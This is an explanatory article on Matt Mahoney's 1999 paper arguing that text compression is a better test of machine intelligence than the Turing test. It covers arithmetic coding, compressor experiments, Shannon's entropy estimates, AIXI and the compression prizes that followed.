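# Matt Mahoney's 1999 paper "Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence"

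## What the 1999 paper proposed and tested

*Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) is a one-page conference paper by Matt Mahoney, then at the Florida Institute of Technology. Mahoney argues that compressing English text as far as possible is harder than passing the Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence. He proposes replacing the Turing test with one that scores programs by how small they can make a standard body of text and still restore it exactly. The paper appeared at AAAI-99, the conference that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held in Orlando, Florida, from July 18 to 22. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists it among the student abstracts, on page 970 of the proceedings.

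The proposal makes three claims of different strength. The first is that a program able to predict text perfectly could hold a conversation that passes for human. The second is that predicting text as well as people do would be enough for this. The third, and broadest, is that any gain in compression is a gain in intelligence. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others, and the paper's experiments almost entirely concern the third.

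### The trouble with the Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a parlor game, the "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to identify which is which. Turing's players were first a man and a woman, and then a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart.

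The game has drawbacks as a measuring instrument, and most of them appeared at the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Shieber (1994), who was one of the referees, described the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The prize committee had spent almost two years planning it, two foundations paid the costs, and ten judges took part. Faulty rented computers kept out two of the four human participants and helped cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. The test yields only a yes or a no, so the committee had to ask the judges to rank the terminals from least to most human to find a winner. Five judges thought the top program, whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation", was a person. By Shieber's count, three thought Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a computer, at least one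 of them because no human would know that much about the subject.

A compression test gives a numerical score and needs no judges. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, called it "quick, quantitative, objective, and repeatable". Legg and Hutter (2007), in the survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, presented the idea as a simple answer to the pass-or-fail problem and likened it to a cloze test, in which a reader shows comprehension by filling in missing words. A numerical score can also show progress far below the passing mark. In 1991 no program was close to fooling a careful judge, so the yes-or-no test could hardly distinguish a poor program from a slightly better one.

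### From prediction to code length

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text, so it needs an estimate of what is likely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the best code for a string x with probability P(x) is log₂ 1/P(x) bits long. For example, if the word after "Roses are" is "red", the compressor uses 1 bit for it if its model gave "red" a probability of 1/2, and 6 bits if the model gave it 1/64, because 64 is 2⁶. Probabilities multiply along a text, so code lengths add, and the total size of the compressed file measures how well the model predicted the whole text.

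The method that turns predictions into an actual code is arithmetic coding. Mahoney (2000), in *Neural Network Compression FAQ*, works through it for the word "the":

1. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The letter t, with probability 0.1, gets the slice from 0.70 to 0.80.
2. The coder divides that slice in the same way. After a t, the letter h has probability 0.2 and gets 0.74 to 0.76.
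3. After "th", the letter e has probability 0.3 and gets 0.746 to 0.752.

The last slice is 0.006 wide, the probability of the whole word (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3). Any number inside it identifies the word. Shannon's formula gives 7.38 bits for a word with this probability. Eight binary digits are always enough, because eight-digit binary fractions are about 0.004 apart, so at least one falls inside the slice. To restore the text, the decompressor runs the same model, finds the slice that contains the number, outputs that slice's letter, and repeats for the next letter.

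Older methods give each character its own code and have to round the length of each code up to a whole number of bits. Mahoney calculates that such codes average 1.667 bits per letter for a text made of three equally likely letters, against an ideal of 1.585. Arithmetic coding rounds only once for the whole text, so it wastes at most about one bit. Compressors can therefore differ much only in their predictions. *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (Mahoney, 2000) concludes that the compression ratio "depends almost entirely on the predictor", and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes the same point about large language models.

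The usual unit is bits per character (bpc), the total code length divided by the number of characters. A compressor that treats 27 characters as equally likely needs log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bpc. Researchers still use this kind of measure. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) ranks 80 language models by ideal code length on newly published text, but divides by bytes where Mahoney divided by characters. It leaves out the size of the model. Mahoney's later benchmark includes the decompressor's size in the score, because otherwise an entrant could hide a copy of the text inside it.

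In the 2006 rationale, Mahoney answers the objection that people, the standard of intelligence here, cannot compress a file. He argues that people are good at the hard part of compression, which is judging how likely a string is. They recognize at once that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod". But they cannot reproduce exactly the same probabilities twice, as compressing and then restoring a text requires, because memory changes and neurons are noisy. A deterministic program does this easily.

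### Why prediction seems to need knowledge

In the paper's example, a judge in the imitation game might ask "What are roses?", and a reader predicting a text might have to continue "Roses are ___". Mahoney suggests that both tasks draw on the same knowledge of the world. Letter statistics are enough to make "roses are rxd" improbable, and a grasp of word order does the same for "roses red are", but neither helps in choosing between "red" and "blue". A model that gives "red" a higher probability must have learned something about roses, or at least about what people write about them, and its better prediction makes the compressed file smaller. The paper supports the step from prediction to conversation with a short argument about probability distributions.

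Predicting "red" after "roses are" may require knowing only what people write about roses. "Roses are red" opens a familiar rhyme, and a program could learn the phrase by counting how often it occurs. Mahoney raised this problem in 2006 as one reason for limiting his benchmark to a gigabyte. He argued that a program with far more text could estimate a sentence's probability by counting its occurrences, whereas a person can judge a sentence they have never seen before. The roses example makes it plausible that good prediction needs knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge a given compressor has.

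The argument also applies only to text. In the FAQ, Mahoney imagines a gigabyte of zeros encrypted with a short password. The file has a one-line description, but no compressor could find it without breaking the cipher. Failure to compress such data does not measure intelligence, so the proposal specifies a standard corpus of natural language.

### Seven compressors and two novels

For the experiment Mahoney ran seven existing programs on Lewis Carroll's *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. (The published abstract has eight programs; the author's copy of the paper has seven.) They represent three families of method:

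- **compress, pkzip and gzip** use Lempel-Ziv coding, which replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence.
- **szip** uses the Burrows-Wheeler method, which sorts the characters of a text by their context and then codes the rearranged stream with simple frequency counts.
- **ha, boa and rkive** use prediction by partial match (PPM). To estimate the chance of an e after "th", a PPM program divides the number of times "the" has occurred so far by the number of times "th" has, and if "th" is new it falls back on the h alone.

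Mahoney first reduced both books to 27 characters, the letters A to Z and the space, because the human figure he wanted for comparison applies to that alphabet. That figure, an upper bound of 1.3 bpc, comes from experiments in which people predicted text character by character. "No compression program has achieved this", Mahoney wrote. The best program, rkive, reached 1.86 bpc on *Alice* and 1.94 on Hardy. The human bound is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about two and a half equally likely characters, and rkive's scores correspond to nearly four.

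The comparison is loose because the human figure of 1.3 bpc came from texts other than the Carroll and Hardy books. The people tested also had a lifetime of reading, whereas these compression methods start each book with no information about English and gather statistics only from the file being compressed. Part of rkive's deficit therefore comes from this lack of experience, which a better algorithm alone would not remove. Because every program fell far short of the human level, the experiment could not test whether a program that reached it would converse like a person. In the FAQ, Mahoney said that his own neural network compressor had not solved AI, since it achieved 2.0 to 2.2 bpc and solving AI would require about 1.

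The numbers support the claim that the measure is repeatable and takes little computing time. In *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*, Mahoney ran the same seven programs on the two books with capitals and punctuation left in. The slowest, rkive, took a little over two minutes to compress *Alice* on a 100 MHz computer. Six of the seven, some in later versions, also appear in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks programs on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia.

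| Program | Method | *Alice*, full text (bpc) | Hardy, full text (bpc) | enwik9 (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compress | Lempel-Ziv | 3.270 | 3.486 | 3.40 |
| pkzip | Lempel-Ziv | 2.884 | 3.288 | 2.59 |
| gzip | Lempel-Ziv | 2.848 | 3.250 | 2.58 |
| ha | PPM | 2.171 | 2.453 | 2.29 |
| szip | Burrows-Wheeler | 2.239 | 2.345 | 1.82 |
| boa | PPM | 2.061 | 2.204 | 1.71 |
| rkive | PPM | 2.055 | 2.120 | not listed |

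These full-text figures are not comparable with the 27-character ones; rkive's scores are about 0.2 bpc higher here for the same two books. But the programs rank in nearly the same order on each text, a much closer agreement than the ten judges in Boston reached about eight terminals. Only ha and szip change places between the novels, and the six programs tested on Wikipedia rank in the same order as on the Hardy novel, though the Wikipedia text is more than a thousand times as long.

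### Learning and scrambling

Mahoney ran two further tests to examine how the compressors achieved their scores. In the learning test, he compressed Hardy's novel with szip, once whole and once as two separate halves. The compressed whole was about 95% of the combined size of the compressed halves. If the halves are about equal and the entire saving belongs to the second, then access to the first half reduced the second's compressed size by about 10%. So the program was learning as it processed the text.

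It is less clear that the compressor was learning English, because the two halves of the novel share an author, a setting and a cast, and "Bathsheba" takes fewer bits to encode after its first appearance. Compressing Hardy's novel after one by a different writer would separate what the compressor learned about English from what it learned about the book. Large language models show a similar effect even though they are already trained. Tan and colleagues compared three models of seven to eight billion parameters on scientific papers, and all three compressed the stretch between 16 and 32 kilobytes better than the one between 1 and 2, by 0.10 to 0.14 bits per byte.

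The scrambling test addressed the same question by swapping letters, words or phrases in the text before compressing it. The swaps do not change letter frequencies, so a program that relied on those alone would compress the scrambled text just as well. A program that exploits spelling should compress less well when letters are swapped, as should one that exploits word order when words are swapped. Mahoney found that the swaps reduced compression more for the better compressors.

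Later researchers have used the same idea to measure language. Montemurro and Zanette (2011), in *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families*, shuffled all the words in a large collection of texts. For English, shuffling raised the estimated entropy, the average information in each word, from 5.7 to 9.1 bits, so word order lowers the entropy by about 3.4 bits per word. The difference was between 3.0 and 3.6 bits for all eight languages they studied. *The statistical trade-off between word order and word structure* destroys word order in one version of a book and masks the regularities inside words in another, then reports each loss separately in bits per character.

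That work supports Mahoney's view that a compressor's loss under scrambling measures the structure it had been using. But the finding that better compressors lose more is partly a result of the test's design. If scrambling removes most of the usable structure, all the programs get similar scores on the scrambled text, so the one with the lowest original score rises the most. Comparing different kinds of swap is more informative. Swapping whole phrases should barely affect a program that predicts from the last few characters, except where the phrases join, but a reader following the story would notice at once.

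Mahoney's test of seven programs on two novels could not show whether exploiting more structure amounts to understanding more, because he had no second measurement, independent of compression, to compare with the scores. None of the programs could answer questions. Legg and Hutter report the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk about the cash award for compressing Wikipedia, Fraser (2026) still asks whether today's much stronger entries learn syntax, semantics "or just formatting". The answer is fairly clear for the 1999 programs. In his 2000 paper, Mahoney classed standard compressors as simple models of character sequences, and in 2006 he wrote that none of the common compression methods modeled text beyond the level of words.

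## Does perfect text prediction imply passing the Turing test?

In Mahoney's mathematical argument, a machine can use the same set of probabilities to choose its own answers in the imitation game or to compress answers that people gave. Mahoney concludes that compression is harder, because a machine needs the correct probabilities to compress optimally but not to win the game.

### The judge in the 1999 argument

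The argument involves three probability distributions over answers to the judge's questions: L for the human player, M for the machine, and J for the judge, who expects people to answer as J predicts. The judge's surprise at an answer x is log₂ 1/J(x), the same formula as for code length. A player's average surprise is a cross entropy, which for the machine is

H_J(M) = Σ M(x) log₂ 1/J(x)

and for the human is H_J(L), with L(x) in place of M(x). The judge takes the less surprising player for the human, so the machine wins when H_J(M) is below H_J(L).

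This can happen when the judge has a poor idea of how people answer, like the judge in Boston who thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. But a machine can win even if the judge's expectations are exactly right (J = L). Suppose people give three possible answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The human's answers then average 1.485 bits of surprise. A machine that always gives the most common answer scores log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, so it wins.

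In compression the roles are reversed. People supply the answers and the machine supplies the probabilities, so the average code length is H_M(L). Its lowest possible value is 1.485 bits, and only M = L reaches it. Four machines show how far the two scores can diverge:

| Machine's probabilities (M) | Judge's average surprise, H_J(M) | Result against the human's 1.485 | Average code length, H_M(L) |
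|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 bits | wins | infinite |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.021 bits | wins | 3.34 bits |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.686 bits | loses | 1.585 bits |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.485 bits | ties | 1.485 bits |

The machine in the second row compresses even worse than the machine in the third row, which treats all three answers as equally likely. Yet the second machine wins the game and the third loses. A perfect compressor ties with the human, so the judge can only guess. Optimal compression is therefore enough to pass, but a program that compresses poorly could also pass.

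Mahoney's judge is a simplification. A more careful judge would ask many such questions and count how often the most common answer came back. A person who gives the most common answer half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving it ten times in a row, whereas the first machine does so every time. Repeating one question in a series of fresh conversations would expose the machine in the same way. If the judge can ask unlimited questions, only a machine with M = L is sure to pass, so passing the test is just as hard as optimal compression. Compression is therefore harder than the test only if the judge is limited, but perfect compression is sufficient to pass with any judge.

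### Turning a predictor into a conversationalist

Mahoney later gave a more constructive version of the argument. Bowery (2005), in *The C-Prize*, proposed a cash award for compressing a large body of text, and asked readers of an internet newsgroup how to convince people that compression measures the quality of an AI. Mahoney replied with what he called a simple proof. Let P(s) be the probability of a string s in human conversation. Then the probability of an answer a to a question q is

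P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. If a perfect compressor needs 40 bits for the question and 42 bits for the question with a certain answer, the answer adds 2 bits. Its probability is therefore 1/4, and the machine should give it one time in four. The string q can also be the entire conversation so far, which keeps the machine consistent with what it has already said.

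Arithmetic coding also provides a way to pick the answers. If a decompressor has processed the conversation so far and then reads random bits instead of a compressed file, it outputs each answer with the probability that its model assigns to it.

Mahoney admitted in the same post that he was "glossing over some assumptions". He had assumed that the judge, the machine and the human player know the same distribution, and that people use the same distribution when they write as when they recognize other people's writing. In his benchmark rationale, last revised in 2009, Mahoney argued that dropping either assumption makes the machine's task easier. If people differ from one another, the judge expects some variation and may attribute the machine's oddities to it. If judges fail to notice answers they would never give themselves, they miss some of the machine's mistakes.

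The first reply is sound if the judge doesn't know the human player. A machine that draws its replies from the distribution of a whole population, conditioned on the conversation so far, answers like a person picked at random from that population. McDermott (2013) similarly argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that a program modeled on someone's aunt only has to sound like somebody's aunt, and doesn't have to fool the aunt's friends.

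The second reply covers only one kind of mismatch. People can also be better at recognizing good writing than at producing it. For example, a reader who could never write a good joke may notice when one falls flat. This skill could help a judge identify an imperfect predictor, though not a perfect one, because a perfect predictor's conversations have exactly the same distribution as a person's and no judge can do better than chance.

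### How close is close enough

Mahoney's defense in 2005 was that the machine only has to be close enough to fool the interrogator, but he put no number on "close enough". The calculation below, which is not his, gets one from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let D be the number of extra bits that the machine's model needs, on average, to encode a human conversation, compared with the true distribution. A judge who reads one conversation, equally likely to come from a person or the machine, can identify the source correctly with probability at most

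1/2 + 1/2 × √(D × ln 2 / 2)

If the machine's excess is 0.0001 bpc, the total over a 2,000-character dialogue is 0.2 bits, and the formula limits the judge's accuracy to about 63%. If the judge instead reads one conversation from each player and has to say which is which, the limit is about 76%. With an excess of 0.01 bpc, the total is 20 bits and the formula guarantees nothing. It is useful only when the total is below about 2.9 bits, however long the conversation is.

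These limits apply to an ideal judge who knows both distributions exactly. Real judges notice much less, so a machine with 20 extra bits might still pass easily, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A compression score also cannot show that a machine is within 0.0001 bpc of perfection. The score is the entropy of the text plus the machine's excess, and nobody knows the entropy of English precisely enough to separate the two. Shannon's bounds on it, 0.6 and 1.3 bpc, differ by 0.7 bpc, which is 7,000 times the excess in the example.

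Another problem is that the score is an average over ordinary text, whereas the judge chooses the questions. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain kind of question, and the machine wastes 100 bits whenever it comes up. The average waste is 0.01 bits per conversation, far too small to matter in the calculation above. But a judge who asked that kind of question would probably identify the machine.

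This leaves the claim about human-level prediction without a proof. People predict text imperfectly, so a machine that only equals their score also uses more bits than a perfect predictor would, and it may make different kinds of errors. It could save bits by remembering more names and dates than any person does and use extra bits because it loses track of an argument, so it could match the human total and still might not seem human in conversation.

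On his dissertation page, *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, Mahoney gives a reason for ranking imperfect models by compression. He argues that a good model usually gives a higher probability than a poor one to a string taken at random from a large body of text, and that a string of several megabytes combines many such small tests into an accurate one. This is a good argument that the compression score identifies the better predictor of that kind of text. But the three-answer example shows that the better predictor isn't necessarily better at passing as human.

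### Objections about memory, the senses and Wikipedia

Mahoney answered the objection that people cannot compress text themselves by saying that they lack only a computer's ability to repeat a computation exactly. The objection also mostly concerns whether good compression is necessary for intelligence, while the 1999 proof concerns only whether it is sufficient.

Human memory poses a problem for the test because people forget the wording of what they read and keep the ideas, whereas a lossless compressor must encode every choice of word. Mahoney agreed that a program that could restate a text's ideas in different words would be a powerful demonstration of AI. But scoring it would take human judges, which he wanted to avoid, and he thought discarding the wording would make the compressed text only slightly smaller. If a sentence has 1,000 equivalent wordings, specifying the right one takes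 log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* adds that any lossy compressor becomes lossless if it also stores a list of corrections. Even typing errors can carry information, since a writer who mixes up y and z may be using another country's keyboard.

The 1,000 wordings are only an illustration, but at 1 bpc those 10 bits would be a tenth of the bits needed to encode a 100-character sentence. A gain of that size matters when programs compete over much smaller differences. Exact wording is a fair test of how well a program impersonates a person, because people have habits of phrasing and a judge might notice their absence. It is harder to defend as a measure of intelligence, because if two programs grasp a text's ideas equally well, the one with the better model of its style scores higher.

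Another common doubt is whether a program can learn from text alone what people learn by looking, such as that the sky is blue. Mahoney replied that a blind person can answer a question about the sky's color after hearing the answer from someone else. Some knowledge, such as how to swim or what a new odor is like, does require a body or senses, but he could think of no way to test it verbally. The Hutter Prize's FAQ cites the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller, and argues that novels contain enough descriptions of scenes for a reader to work out spatial relations without ever seeing a picture.

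Keller is an imperfect example because she learned language through touch, but the reply does not depend on her. The Turing test uses only text, so a machine's lack of sensory experience matters only if it affects what the machine writes. A perfect predictor of human writing would by definition show no such effect. Mahoney called it an open question whether any program could become a good predictor from text alone.

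The choice of Wikipedia is a more serious problem for the proof, because the formula P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q) works only if P describes conversations. Legg and Hutter also imagine a very large corpus of dialogue when they argue that an extremely good compressor could pass the Turing test. They reason that a machine fails when it produces a sentence that would be improbable for a human, and that a good enough compressor assigns such sentences low probability at each point. A perfect model of Wikipedia would predict how an encyclopedia article continues after the words "What are roses?", which is not how a person replies to a stranger in a chat.

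Mahoney conceded in 2005 that Wikipedia was not fully representative of human communication, but thought it "close enough". He argued that a compressor has to learn syntax, meaning and coherence to compress it well. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what programs learn, and the proof does not support it. He later took a more modest position in the rationale, writing that a program able to compress the Wikipedia text as well as people can predict it would have solved the problem of building a language model, and that collecting the knowledge for a particular application was a different problem.

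### Does passing the test show intelligence?

Even a proof that compression implies passing the Turing test would not persuade people who think it is an inadequate test of intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that stores every possible one-hour conversation in which its own side sounds sensible. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and types the next line. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any one-hour test.

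John Searle raised a broader doubt with his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions for answering messages in Chinese. The answers pass for a native speaker's, but Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, answers Block by estimating that the observable universe could store at most about 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so there are about 10²⁰⁰ plausible texts of some 670 characters, or 140 words. A machine that relied on stored answers would therefore run out of them in less than a minute of conversation. This makes the lookup table impractical, though Block needed only its logical possibility. McDermott challenges even that use of the table, because an automatic procedure could produce it by rewriting a working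 model of a human mind in a faster form. It would then not be obvious that the table lacks whatever intelligence the model had.

Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, kept the conversation but also required the machine to hold its knowledge in compressed form. Block's table fails this requirement because it is enormous. The requirement goes beyond outward behavior, as does Mahoney's later benchmark, which counts the size of the decompressor. It is less effective against Searle, who would make the same objection to a short program as to a long one.

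Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, explain that Dowe and Hajek thought the ability to find patterns was necessary for intelligence but might not be sufficient. If they are right, adding compression to the Turing test makes more sense than replacing the test with it, because conversation can reveal failings that the compression score doesn't measure. But this would bring back human judges, with the expense and inconsistency that Mahoney wanted to eliminate.

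Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe the wider disagreement over whether intelligence is all about induction, prediction and compression. Supporters point out that finding patterns draws on other abilities, such as remembering past observations and deducing whether a theory is consistent. Critics reply that some people whom everyone considers intelligent excel only at particular skills. In *Compression and intelligence* (2011), Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das warn against a "naive view" that equates intelligence with compression, and ask instead where and why an intelligent system needs compression.

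### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter, who later founded the prize, developed a more general link between compression and intelligence in 2000. In his theory, an agent exchanges messages with its environment rather than conversing with a judge. The environment also sends a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

The ideal agent in this theory is AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each additional bit. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. The shortest program that reproduces the observations is also their best possible compression, so AIXI learns about its world by compressing what it has seen. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) derived a measure of intelligence from the theory, on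 which AIXI gets the highest possible score. The measure is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. Mahoney gives a short proof by contradiction in his rationale. Suppose such a program existed. Then a small search program could use it to find and print the first string whose shortest description is at least 10,000 bits long. But the search program is a description of that string and is much shorter than 10,000 bits. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length, but its running time doubles with each bit of that length. At 100 bits there are already about 10³⁰ programs to try.

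In the discussion of Bowery's prize, Mahoney said that the hard part was less Hutter's proof than "arguing whether it means anything". For the proof to matter, one has to accept that a reward-seeking agent is a good model of human behavior and that the universe is computable. He found both assumptions reasonable but thought others might not.

Unlike a text compressor, AIXI also has a goal, in the form of the reward, and a planner that works out which actions will achieve it. The Hutter Prize's FAQ likewise treats prediction as a matter of compression and choosing actions as a matter of decision theory. Legg and Hutter criticize tests based on predicting a fixed sequence because success in the world takes "more than an insightful spectator". A perfect predictor of amateur chess games, for example, would play like an amateur. To play better, it would need the goal of winning and a way to search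 for moves that achieve it.

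## How well people and programs predict English

Testing whether human-level prediction is enough for conversation requires knowing how well people predict. Mahoney's upper bound of 1.3 bpc comes from guessing experiments that Claude Shannon ran around 1950, and later researchers have had trouble replacing that bound with a measured value.

### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon first tried to calculate the entropy of English from published tables. For the 27-character alphabet, single-letter frequencies give 4.03 bits per character (bpc), letter pairs 3.32 and word frequencies 2.14. There were no tables for long sequences, and tables for short sequences miss patterns that span a phrase or a sentence. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) used a person's predictions instead, since a speaker implicitly has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language".

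In the simplest version of Shannon's guessing experiment, the subject guessed each character of an unfamiliar passage and was told the right answer after a miss. One subject got 89 of 129 characters right, and most of the misses came at the start of a word or syllable. In the fuller version, now called the Shannon game, the subject kept guessing until correct, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. He pointed out that the list of numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin who always guessed the same way could use it to restore the text. The player therefore does the encoding half of compression, and the list is the compressed file.

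Shannon's main experiment used 100 passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. The subject's first guess at the next character was right 60 times in 100 when given the 14 preceding characters, and 80 times in 100 when given the 100 preceding characters. With 100 preceding characters, the most guesses needed for any character was 14.

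These counts don't fix the entropy, because they record the order of the guesses and leave out how confident the guesser was. Suppose a subject is right first time on 80% of characters and second time on the other 20%. Perhaps every character was an 80–20 choice, in which case the entropy is 0.72 bits. Or perhaps 60% of the characters were certain and the other 40% were coin tosses between two letters. The guess counts would be the same, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that these two situations are the extremes. If p_r is the fraction of characters that take r guesses, then the entropy H satisfies

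Σ r(p_r − p_(r+1)) log₂ r ≤ H ≤ Σ p_r log₂ (1/p_r)

For the subject who was right first time in 80 of 100 trials, the bounds are 0.648 and 1.242 bpc.

The lower bound is less reliable than the upper bound because it assumes that the guesser always tries the most likely letter first, which people sometimes don't do. Someone who always got a perfectly predictable letter on the second try would have a "lower bound" of 2 bits, even though the true entropy is zero. The upper bound holds for any consistent guesser, but 100 trials is a small sample. When Mahoney smoothed the counts to fill the gaps between the rarer guess numbers, the bounds rose to 0.678 and 1.431.

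### Betting on the next letter

Thomas Cover and Roger King (1978) tried to measure the missing confidence by having people gamble. Each subject divided a stake among the 27 possible next characters, and the game paid 27 times the amount bet on the correct one. A subject who bet half the stake on the correct character would end up with 13.5 times the original stake. The best long-run strategy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities one actually assigns, so the subject's code length can be calculated from the growth of the money as a single value instead of a pair of bounds.

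Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives their results as 1.3 to 1.7 bpc for individuals and 1.3 for the subjects combined. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports them as 1.29 to 1.90 for twelve people betting on the Jefferson biography, and 1.26 and 1.30 for two people betting on longer passages from a psychology book.

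Mahoney thought the betting figures were too high, because people tend to overrate unlikely events, as they do when they buy lottery tickets. A bettor who puts 10% of every stake on letters that never come up raises the figure by log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bpc. That is about a fifth of the gap between Shannon's 0.6 and 1.3.

### A compressor plays the game

Mahoney's own approach was to find out where between Shannon's bounds the true value usually lies. For a person this is unknown, but for a compressor it is simply the compressed size. He modified his neural network compressor to rank all 27 characters at each point, and counted the rank of the correct one as its number of guesses. He then calculated Shannon's bounds from the ranks and compared them with the program's actual code length. These are his results for Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*:

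| Characters of text | Lower bound (bpc) | Actual code length (bpc) | Upper bound (bpc) | Position between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.013 | 3.028 | 3.131 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 1.600 | 2.375 | 2.670 | 0.72 |
| 731,361 | 1.416 | 2.061 | 2.448 | 0.63 |

As the program learned more, the actual value moved toward the lower bound. It also did so on *Alice in Wonderland* when Mahoney gave the program more preceding characters to work from. He attributed this to a better predictor being nearly certain of some letters, such as those at the end of a word, and unsure of others, which is the case the lower bound describes. A person's certainty should vary even more, because a person knows grammar and follows the story. He therefore assumed a position below 0.6 for natural language, which gives an entropy of about 1.1 bpc or less when applied to his smoothed version of Shannon's data.

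This is a long extrapolation. The program used only the last five characters and had no information about words, so its behavior may be a poor guide to a reader's. The trend had also stopped by the end of the *Alice* test, where the position was 0.657 with four characters of context and 0.660 with five. Even if the estimate is right, it is mainly an estimate of the human score. The entropy of English could be lower, because people are not ideal predictors.

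Mahoney noted that a 1996 language model by Ronald Rosenfeld had already reached 1.22 bits per character, but that it was unclear whether the problem had been solved, because the uncertainty was "not in the models, but in the human benchmark".

### Larger experiments

Attempts to repeat Shannon's experiment mostly gave worse human scores. Ren and colleagues list one earlier study with two subjects at 1.63 and 1.67 bits per character, and another with eight subjects whose upper bounds ranged from 1.62 to 3.00. They say Shannon's only subject was his wife, who seems to have been unusually good at the game.

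Their own version is by far the largest, with 172,954 predictions by 683 people on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants' first guess was right less than 20% of the time at the start of a sentence and nearly 80% of the time after about 100 characters. The lowest upper bound they measured was 1.407 bpc, with 69 characters of context. They then fitted a curve and extended it to unlimited context, which gave 1.22 bpc.

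Ren and colleagues also found that an estimate may need about 1,000 predictions at each context length to stabilize (Shannon had 100), and that smaller samples can make the entropy look too low. However, they could not stop subjects from looking up the sentences or check how well the subjects knew English, and their estimate of 1.22 depends on the choice of curve. They also tried the betting game, but most subjects gave up before finishing.

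Language models can use far more context than people had in these experiments. Scheibner and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models and the Entropy of English* that in many texts the code length keeps falling as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. An experiment that shows people 100 characters therefore cannot reach the entropy of English, however many people take part. Programs now score well below the human estimates. In *Nacrith*, Tacconelli (2026) reports 0.723 bits per byte for a compressor built around a language model, tested on one document published after the model's training data ended. People had not been tested on that document.

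In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) compared how well people and models predict the next token. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process. In the first experiment, people read web text and guessed the next token. They were right about 29% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. In the second, people saw the real next token beside one that a small model had proposed, and rated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a human code length, and people did worse than even Ada, one of the smallest GPT-3 models.

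The first result is hard to dismiss, although people have no practice at guessing tokens, and a compressor needs more than the most likely token. The second is weaker because it infers a probability over tens of thousands of tokens from choices between two. People are also bad at putting numbers on their beliefs, which was a problem with Cover and King's bettors too. A person who is 99% sure and wrong loses 6.6 bits on that one answer. Better training in stating odds might narrow the gap in code length, but it would not change the gap in first guesses. Programs had therefore probably overtaken people at this kind of prediction by 2022.

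### From a one-page paper to a cash prize

In the 2005 newsgroup discussion with Bowery, Mahoney said he had tried to turn his test into a contest the year before by proposing a $50,000 compression prize to the US National Science Foundation, "but they would not fund it". Bowery named the 1999 paper as one of the inspirations for his own C-Prize. Contestants would submit a program that takes no input and prints the whole corpus. A winner who raised the record compression ratio from 5 to 6 would get a sixth of the fund.

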